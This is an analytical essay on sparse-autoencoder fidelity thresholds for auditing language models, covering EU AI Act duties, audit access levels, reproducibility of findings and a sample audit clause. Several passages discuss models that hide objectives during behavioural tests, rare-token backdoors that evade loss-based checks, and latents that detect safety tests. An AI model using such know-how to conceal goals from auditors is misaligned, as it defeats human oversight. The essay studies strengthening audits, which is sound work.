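A fair comparison of model sizes would use the same training method, relative depth and sparsity for every model. Gao and colleagues came close to this in 2024 with a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With 32 latents active at a time, larger models needed a larger dictionary of latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Their error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew, so a stricter threshold would put them at a greater disadvantage.

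A small difference in this rate can greatly change the dictionary width needed to halve the error. If error is proportional to width^(−0.18), the dictionary must be about 47 times as wide. If the exponent is −0.15, it must be about 100 times as wide. These figures ignore any error floor, which would make halving the error harder.

Newer evidence agrees with this but doesn't isolate the effect of model size. Delisle and Tan used the same recipe for every model, with 64 active latents and a dictionary four times as wide as the activation. Their SAEs explained more of the variance outside the dominant direction for GPT-2 than for models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, but showed no clear trend among the larger models. Larger models also have longer activation vectors, so 64 latents is smaller relative to their dimension.

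Zaher and colleagues propose an explanation based more on the shape of the activations than on model size. Activations may lie on curved surfaces, whereas any small set of latents spans a flat one. The flat surface closely matches the curved one near a given point, but the gap between them grows with curvature and with distance from that point. To test this, they trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. A surface's number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly error fell as dictionaries widened, and its curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

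In the Gemma 2 models, measures of curvature predicted how much each layer gained from extra width, including at layers held out of the fit. At the six layers where Zaher and colleagues could estimate an error floor, those with more curvature and more dimensions had higher floors. Six layers is a small sample, but if the pattern holds, a fixed error limit would be harder to meet for a model with more curved activations, however much effort its developer put into the SAE. More encouragingly, five sixths of the way through the Gemma 2 models, the rate of improvement with width was within about 0.03 of the 0.18 that Gao and colleagues found at the same relative depth in GPT-4. An auditor might therefore be able to adjust a threshold for depth, although this comparison covers only one depth.

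Developers don't usually widen their dictionaries in line with model size. McDougall and colleagues offer the same range of widths, from about 16,000 to a million latents, for Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes SAEs with about 32,000 latents for a model of 2 billion parameters and 80,000 for one of 27 billion. If Gao's finding carries over, the SAEs for the larger models in these collections should have higher errors at the same L0, and would tend to fail a single threshold more often. Neither collection includes a model above 35 billion parameters, so they give little indication of what meeting a threshold would require for the largest models.

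### Passing without better latents

A developer whose SAE fails can often make it pass without improving the latents, most simply by raising L0. In the extreme case, the dictionary has two latents for every coordinate of the activation, one for positive values and one for negative values. For Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, the dictionary would have 4,608 latents, with about half of them active on any token. This SAE needs no training and reconstructs every activation exactly. It would pass any limit on explained variance, loss, compute or behaviour, but an auditor would learn nothing from it that the raw coordinates didn't already show. Only the margin rule would be likely to reject it, because a random dictionary with that many active latents could also reconstruct almost everything.

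Some published SAEs are close to this extreme. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports seven SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of roughly 1,400 to 2,000. The largest training budget was 100 times the smallest, yet all seven recovered between 98.8% and 99.7% of the loss. A 98% threshold would have accepted them all, even though their absorption scores ranged from 10% to 27%. The SAE with the least absorption had one of the smallest budgets.

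Moderately increasing L0 helps a developer meet a limit on the loss gap more than it helps them meet one on explained variance, as the Qwen3 results in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* showed. If the standard caps L0, the developer can widen the dictionary instead. Under the scaling law for GPT-4, with 128 active latents, widening the dictionary from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million raises explained variance from about 66% to 77%. Some of the new latents may represent real features that the smaller dictionary missed. But extra width can also lower the error without improving the latents, and it tends to increase absorption and reduce sensitivity.

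Changing L0 and width together makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to an improvement. For each of its two mixture-of-experts models, *Qwen-Scope* lists one SAE with 32,000 latents and an L0 of 50 and another with 128,000 latents and an L0 of 100. If the second had a smaller loss gap, an auditor with only these two SAEs couldn't tell whether the greater width or the higher L0 was responsible.

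A third option is to train the SAE on the quantity that the rule measures. McDougall and colleagues fine-tune some of their SAEs to preserve the model's output as well as its activations:

loss = (MSE + αβ·KL) / (1 + β), with α = MSE / KL

MSE is the reconstruction error and KL is the KL divergence. The factor α, which training treats as a constant, rescales the divergence to the same size as the error. If the error is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.05, α is 4. With β = 1, both terms then equal 0.2, so a 10% cut in either lowers the loss by the same amount. A larger β gives the output divergence more weight.

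McDougall and colleagues fine-tune SAEs on output divergence to find latents that matter for the model's predictions, and this may well produce better latents. But the SAE could instead learn corrections that steer the later layers to the right next token without representing how the model reached it, and the loss gap would fall in either case. Low divergence is therefore weaker evidence about the latents once developers have trained the SAE to reduce it. Explained variance would be a useful check here because the fine-tuning gives it less weight.

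### Which loss level an explanation should reach

Every loss rule requires a threshold, and researchers disagree about how to choose it. A threshold set at the model's full performance would make the explanation too long to use. A low threshold would be too easy to meet, because a simple table of which words tend to follow which already recovers most of the loss on the usual percentage scale.

One proposal draws on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how the shape of the loss around a network's trained weights affects what the network learns. The theory suggests a very fine scale, roughly the improvement in loss from memorising one training example. The proposal describes this as too fine for interpretability and suggests a coarser "natural" scale, the difference in loss between the model and a much better one.

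The proposal also includes a way to test a finding at a chosen loss level. The researcher adds noise to the model's weights while taking gradient steps that keep the loss near that level, then checks whether the finding still holds in the degraded model. The noise should destroy mechanisms that take a lot of information to specify but contribute little to performance, such as memorised quotations, and leave more general mechanisms intact.

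In a reply, Heimersheim accepts the general idea but questions most of the details. If the researcher wants to explain the original model, it isn't obvious why a degraded copy is needed. The natural scale is also unclear. Suppose the model has a loss of 3.5 and a much better one has a loss of 0.5. Heimersheim asks whether the researcher should explain only the parts needed to reach a loss of 6.5, which is 3.5 plus the difference of 3. A loss level also doesn't identify one set of general mechanisms, because a model with a few very general mechanisms and a few memorised facts could have the same loss as one with many mechanisms of intermediate generality.

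The author answered that the degraded model is meant to remove confounding details. A finding that still holds in a much rougher model probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the test sentences. The author also conceded that the natural scale is too fine for most current experiments. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) have continued this line of work in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*.

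For an audit, the method seems useful for confirming that a common behaviour has a general mechanism, but badly suited to ruling out a rare behaviour. Suppose a backdoor affects one token in a million and changes the loss on that token by 10 bits. It changes the average loss by only 0.00001 bits, which is 50,000 times smaller than a 0.5-bit limit. Degrading the model would probably remove the backdoor early, along with the memorised quotations.

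Heimersheim prefers to state the level as compute or model size, which suggests a way to choose the threshold. If smaller models in the same family show the audited behaviour only above 30% of the original model's compute, a compute equivalent of 10% is too low, because the explanation may describe a model without the behaviour. A compute equivalent of 40% would be more reassuring but not sufficient, because two models with the same loss can have different abilities.

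### Whether to fix a number anyway

The arguments for a fixed threshold are mostly practical. A regulator can enforce it without judging each SAE from scratch, developers know in advance what they have to reach, and nobody can lower it after seeing the results. It also makes audits comparable, at least when they use the same layer, L0 and test text. Even if a fixed threshold is sometimes wrong, it may still be better than negotiating one for each audit, since the developer usually knows more than the auditor and would tend to win.

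A fixed minimum can also catch SAEs that are plainly broken. In one experiment, *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* used a single random reshuffling of the whole dictionary to reassign each active latent's strength to another latent. The loss gap rose substantially in all three models, although L0 and the strengths themselves were unchanged.

The case against a minimum fidelity score is that passing it is weak evidence that the SAE is good. In *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), an ordinary BatchTopK SAE for Qwen3-8B and two variants that choose latents by cosine similarity differed by at most 0.4% in explained variance, and all three recovered 99.1% to 99.3% of the loss. Yet when a classifier could use only one latent to detect a concept, its average accuracy was 67% with the ordinary SAE and 81% with either variant. No threshold on those fidelity scores could have usefully separated the SAEs,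 and the accuracy gap is large enough to change whether an auditor finds a concept.

A fixed threshold also gives developers a reason to work on L0, width and output training instead of on the latents. This seems to weaken the comparability argument, because two SAEs may have reached the same score in different ways, and the more heavily developers optimise for it, the less comparable their SAEs' scores become.

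On balance, an auditor can justify rejecting an SAE for failing a fixed threshold, but not trusting one for passing it. The limit tied to behaviour is the most comparable across models, because losing a fifth of an ability is a similar failure in a small model and a large one. But it only works if the model has the behaviour, as GPT-2's score on WinoGrande shows. An auditor who wants to establish that a model has no tendency to sabotage can't measure how much of that tendency the SAE preserves. The auditor could train a copy of the model to show the behaviour and apply the limit to the copy, but the training might make the concept stronger, and easier for the SAE to reconstruct, than in a model that acquired it by accident.

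## What audit rules require and how a fidelity clause could be written

A fidelity threshold would bind a developer only if a law, a technical standard or an audit contract contained one. The EU AI Act requires companies to document how some AI systems work and to help people interpret their output, but these provisions set no minimum score for interpretability tools.

### What the EU AI Act requires

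The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, normally its developer, to prepare extensive technical documentation. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* requires the documentation to cover "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures that help users interpret the output. The provider must also report its testing metrics and explain why its performance metrics suit the system.

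In the European Commission's text of the AI Act, *Article 13* requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* adds that human overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available. *Article 86* gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

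A provider could probably meet all these duties without an SAE. The phrase "general logic" appears in a list of design specifications, next to the main design choices and what the system optimises for, so a description of the architecture and training may be enough. An employer could tell a rejected applicant that the system ranked candidates and that a missing qualification lowered the score. Interpretability evidence would help show whether such an explanation is true, but the Act sets no method for checking this. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, asked the EU for guidelines to ensure that explanations are meaningful in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026).

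In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* left these provisions unchanged but postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the supporting technical standards were late. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Smaller companies may file their documentation on a simplified form. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, this option is now open to companies with up to 749 employees and a turnover of at most €150 million.

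The amendment did not postpone the right to an explanation, and the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is unclear how useful the right will be before then.

A numerical fidelity threshold could still appear elsewhere, such as in the delayed European standards, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a law outside Europe. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared 21 governance instruments from around the world and noted that Article 14 requires correct interpretation without defining such a threshold. But they checked only four of the 21 against the primary legal text, so their survey can't establish that no threshold exists.

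### What each level of audit lets an auditor see

Even if a rule contained a threshold, an auditor would need the model's activations to check it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit justifies and what access it needs. The last column applies the levels to SAE evidence, which the proposal doesn't discuss.

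| Level | Typical length | Access to the model | What the auditor could do with an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box: queries and output probabilities | Read the developer's scores |
| AAL-2 | Months | Grey-box: some access to internals | Recompute the scores, if access includes activations |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box: full access to all models and training data | Train new SAEs and baselines |
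| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs and hardware checks | Also rule out most tampering with the model or records |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They loosely estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. They list "comprehensive interpretability research" among the methods for AAL-3, which they judged infeasible in January 2026 and possible by early 2027 only with significant investment.

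Requiring auditors to train their own SAEs would therefore go beyond what the proposal recommends for now. At AAL-2, the developer could train the SAEs and the auditor could recompute a sample of the results, as the proposal suggests for other internal tests. A developer could also let an AAL-1 auditor query a copy of the model with the SAE inserted. The auditor could then measure the KL divergence on private text without seeing any activations, but would have to trust that the developer had inserted the right SAE.

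The amended AI Act could help with access. It lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to the AI systems it supervises and appoint outside auditors. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these are systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI in very large online platforms. The provision on access doesn't specify whether it covers activations.

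### Why behavioural tests are not enough for some claims

Auditors without access to a model's activations usually rely on behavioural tests, which examine only what the model does. Seth and Sankarapu argue that regulators increasingly want assurance about properties that such tests can't verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during every test gives the same results as a model without one, so more behavioural tests wouldn't distinguish them. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for other claims, including limits on bias and the presence of a capability.

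This argument is right about perfect concealment. But if a model conceals its objective imperfectly, a clean test result still makes it less likely that the model has that objective. SAEs have the same weakness when they can't express a concept, so the argument supports combining behavioural and internal evidence, but not trusting internal evidence alone. Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability isn't mature enough to close the gap by itself.

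They propose a voluntary pilot in which a developer would support a claim with three kinds of internal evidence, none of which needs an SAE:

- a classifier on the model's activations, with an AUC of at least 0.95 on new examples
- an experiment that disables parts of the model and changes its refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations
- a comparison showing that the relevant structure emerged during safety training.

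These are numerical minimums for interpretability evidence, but they are only proposed. A classifier could meet the AUC minimum of 0.95 while catching only half of the deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%, if its scores for honest and deceptive responses follow bell curves of equal spread. The classifiers that inspired the minimum caught 95% to 99% at that rate.

The pilot also accepts only claims that an auditor can test on a set of examples, such as "the model refuses to help make biological weapons". The claim that a model has no hidden objectives is hard to put in this form, although claims of that kind motivated the proposal. The procedural rules are more useful for a fidelity clause. The developer can't negotiate the minimums down, both sides agree on a computing budget beforehand, and the auditor publishes the result even if the evidence fails.

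### Whether two analysts would reach the same finding

A fidelity score doesn't show whether a second analyst, with the same model and equally reasonable settings, would reach the same finding. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this for circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components that researchers propose to explain a behaviour. The test had GPT-2 small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

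Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score connections, how to disable them, which metric to use and how strictly to limit the circuit's size. Every option came from published work. After Mahale excluded one scoring method that crashed on this task, 15,840 combinations remained. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a provider might file under the AI Act. Each statement listed which layers mattered most (early, middle or late) and whether the circuit was sparse, moderate or distributed.

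Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement, because the others yielded no circuit that met the size rule. Two of these combinations, picked at random, gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1% of them, described a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, from 28.5%, described a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers. A regulator who received both statements would have no reason to think they described the same behaviour in the same model.

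Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale left size out of the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%. Random circuits disagreed 38.2% of the time in the same comparison, so the real circuits contained information but were only moderately more consistent than chance.

Standardising any one choice did not eliminate the disagreement. The choice of metric affected the statements most, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed when it was standardised. The size of the circuits depended mainly on how the analyst disabled connections and what replaced them, and standardising either of those choices hardly reduced the disagreement. A standards body could therefore standardise the setting that changes the tool most and still leave most of the conflicting findings unresolved.

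Mahale proposes a rule for deciding when such evidence is fit to file. The analyst lists all the defensible settings, runs them, and calculates the share that agree with the most common finding:

π = settings that give the most common finding / settings that give any finding

The evidence is fit to file at tolerance α if π ≥ 1 − α. Mahale considered tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%. The circuits failed all three, because their π was 41.1% and even the 20% tolerance requires at least 80%.

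This rule spares a regulator from deciding which settings are correct. But 80% agreement is a weak standard, because two randomly chosen analysts would disagree 32% to 36% of the time, depending on how the other 20% of settings are divided. The rule also ignores settings that give no finding. If they counted as disagreement, the circuits' 41.1% would fall to 19.6%.

A provider could also influence the result by choosing which settings to list. If six of ten settings agree, the share that agrees is 60%. Adding 20 near-copies of an agreeing setting raises it to 26 out of 30, or 87%. Mahale's own mix of settings became uneven by accident, with one metric accounting for a quarter of the planned combinations but just over half of those that produced a statement.

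The study covers only one small model and one task, and it tests circuits rather than SAEs. Its 73.2% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often SAE findings would disagree, but the same method can be applied to SAEs.

### Applying the filing rule to sparse autoencoders

Suppose a developer claims that a latent that detects safety tests affects whether a model refuses harmful requests. The auditor writes a program that uses labelled examples to find the latent that best detects safety tests. The program then switches that latent off, while adding back the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. It records one of three findings: refusals change by at least ten percentage points, they change by less, or no latent detects safety tests well enough.

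The auditor could run this program on SAEs with three L0s, two widths, two designs and three training seeds, which makes 36 combinations. If 30 show a large change, four show a small one and two have no suitable latent, the agreement is 30/36, or 83%. The claim would pass at a tolerance of 20% and fail at 10%. Two randomly chosen SAEs would give different results 30% of the time.

Training seeds belong in the list because a training seed changes an SAE's dictionary and can change which latents have the largest effects. Seeds hardly mattered in Mahale's study, but there the seed only determined which prompts the analyst used.

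If all six dissenting SAEs have the lowest L0, the auditor may suspect that this L0 is too low to give clean latents. That could justify excluding that setting, but only if the auditor set the test for exclusion before seeing the findings. Otherwise, a developer could remove inconvenient settings until the rest agreed.

Running every combination may take too long. At 12 hours per SAE, as in Korznikov's experiments, 36 SAEs would take 18 days on one GPU. A faster method is for the auditor to test a random sample of settings from the full list. The developer must not choose the sample. If 14 sampled settings all agree, the auditor can be 95% confident that at least 80% of the full list agrees. At the same confidence, showing at least 90% agreement takes 29 settings, and showing at least 95% takes 59.

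A finding can be false even if every SAE supports it. If 36 SAEs trained on generic text all lacked a latent for reward-model bias, like the one in the hidden-objective game, auditors using any of them would wrongly conclude that the model had no such concept. The list should therefore include SAEs trained on different data.

Vague claims can pass easily too. Mahale's circuits with 5,000 or more connections always produced the same statement, probably because they included so much of the model. A similarly vague claim about an SAE is that some latent responds to a concept, which is likely to be true even of a random dictionary. An auditor can detect such claims by running the same program on SAEs with frozen random parts.

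### Guidelines that can change

A list of requirements may also make a poor study look good. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the field to develop audit guidelines but warn that passing a checklist can create "a false sense of rigor". They start with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods differed.

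Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that don't fit into papers. Researchers would also use it to revise guidelines as the evidence changes. The guidelines would set minimum requirements and leave other choices to the researcher. For SAEs, the early suggestions include checking whether a latent fails to activate on some cases of its concept and testing whether absorption is the cause. Lan and colleagues also recommend running any method on a null baseline to confirm that its results are worse there.

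One precedent is a set of reporting rules for microarrays, which biologists use to measure the activity of many genes at once. The rules specify what researchers must report so that others can interpret and reproduce an experiment. This seems a better model for SAEs than a single pass mark, because readers can reassess a full report when standards improve, which they can't do with a certificate that records only a pass.

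Companies need to know what they must do, and they can't if a guideline changes every few months. A regulator could put the procedure in a stable rule and the numbers in a guideline with a fixed review date. Each audit would use the version in force when it began. Lan and colleagues also advise against adopting any audit system before people have tested and refined it in practice, so a first version should be a trial.

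### An illustrative clause

The example clause below doesn't come from any law or standard. It would fit better in a technical standard or an audit contract than in the AI Act itself, and its numbers are starting points for a trial.

*A developer may use a sparse autoencoder as evidence for a safety finding only if the following conditions are met.*

1. *Claim.* The developer states the finding in one sentence, says whether it concerns presence, cause, explanation or absence, and names a result that would refute it.
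2. *Layer.* The auditor chooses the layer before seeing any fidelity scores and records the reason.
3. *Metric definition.* The developer publishes the formula and code for every score. The scores include explained variance with and without the first principal component, KL divergence, and the share of the audited behaviour that survives when the reconstruction replaces the activation. That share must be at least 80%.
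4. *Data.* The auditor chooses the test text, keeps it from the developer until testing ends, and includes text from the setting that the finding is about. The report gives the context length and any excluded tokens.
5. *SAE settings.* The developer discloses the design, width, L0, training data, training length and seed, and uses the same L0 and activation rule in the audit as in training.
6. *Baseline margin.* On the test that supports the finding, the SAE beats versions with a frozen random decoder by more than the 95% margin of error, over at least five training seeds.
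7. *Worst-case error.* The report gives the KL divergence for each topic and for the worst 1% of tokens. The auditor reads a sample of those tokens and checks whether the unreconstructed part contains the audited concept.
8. *Repeat analysis.* The developer and auditor agree on a list of defensible settings. The auditor draws 14 at random, and all must give the same finding. A setting that gives no finding counts as disagreement.
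9. *Independent confirmation.* A method that doesn't use the SAE supports the finding. For an absence finding, the auditor also reports how often the whole procedure detects the problem in models trained to have it.

The 80% in the metric item is the limit tied to behaviour, one of the six threshold rules. To support a finding that a problem is absent, the auditor would have to measure this limit on the models trained to have the problem.

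The trained SAE's narrow lead in Korznikov's one-latent probing test suggests that the baseline item could be hard to meet. A developer who struggles to meet it could train more seeds to narrow the margin, or use a finding that relies on several latents.

### Who would check each item

| Item | Who checks it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The regulator or customer who will rely on the finding | The written report |
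| Layer | The auditor | Activations at several layers |
| Metric definition | The auditor, by recomputing the scores | Activations, output probabilities and the ability to replace activations |
| Data | The auditor | The ability to run private text through the model |
| SAE settings | The auditor | The SAE's weights and training logs |
| Baseline margin | The auditor or a contractor | A large sample of activations and enough compute to train SAEs |
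| Worst-case error | The auditor and a specialist in the topic | Results for each token, with the text |
| Repeat analysis | A second analyst who doesn't know the first finding | The same as for the baseline margin, plus the program that produces the finding |
| Independent confirmation | A separate team | Activations or behavioural tests, and permission to train copies of the model for absence findings |

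An AAL-1 auditor could check the claim and little else without relying on the developer. An AAL-2 auditor could check most of the other items if the access agreement covered activations, though the developer might have to supply the compute for the baselines and the repeat analysis. To train copies of the model for an absence finding, the auditor must be able to modify it, which many AAL-2 agreements might not allow. If a developer can't offer that access, the auditor can still report on presence or cause but should not certify absence.

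The developer has good reasons to protect its model's weights and activations. Brundage and colleagues suggest secure test environments where auditors can run their analyses but can't take the data away, and where the developer can't watch or influence the tests. These environments would also keep the auditor's private text from becoming training data for the next SAE. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference if a developer refuses access without an adequate reason.

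The proposal also includes certificates that lapse when the conditions behind them change. For an SAE, the obvious condition is that the model's weights stay the same. Further training can change what a latent detects while its label in the developer's records stays the same, so a model update should at least trigger a new test of the latents the finding relies on.

Even a strict version of this clause can't stop a developer from submitting a true but unimportant finding. An SAE might pass all nine items for the claim that a latent detects French, and the developer might then advertise the model as "independently audited for interpretability". Whoever relies on the audit has to decide whether the claim answers the safety question, so the table assigns that check to the regulator or customer.

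Before anyone adopts such a clause, regulators could test it on models with known hidden behaviours, such as those in *AuditBench*. Auditors would apply the clause to a mix of true and false findings without knowing which were which. If it accepted many false findings or rejected most true ones, regulators would know which items to change.
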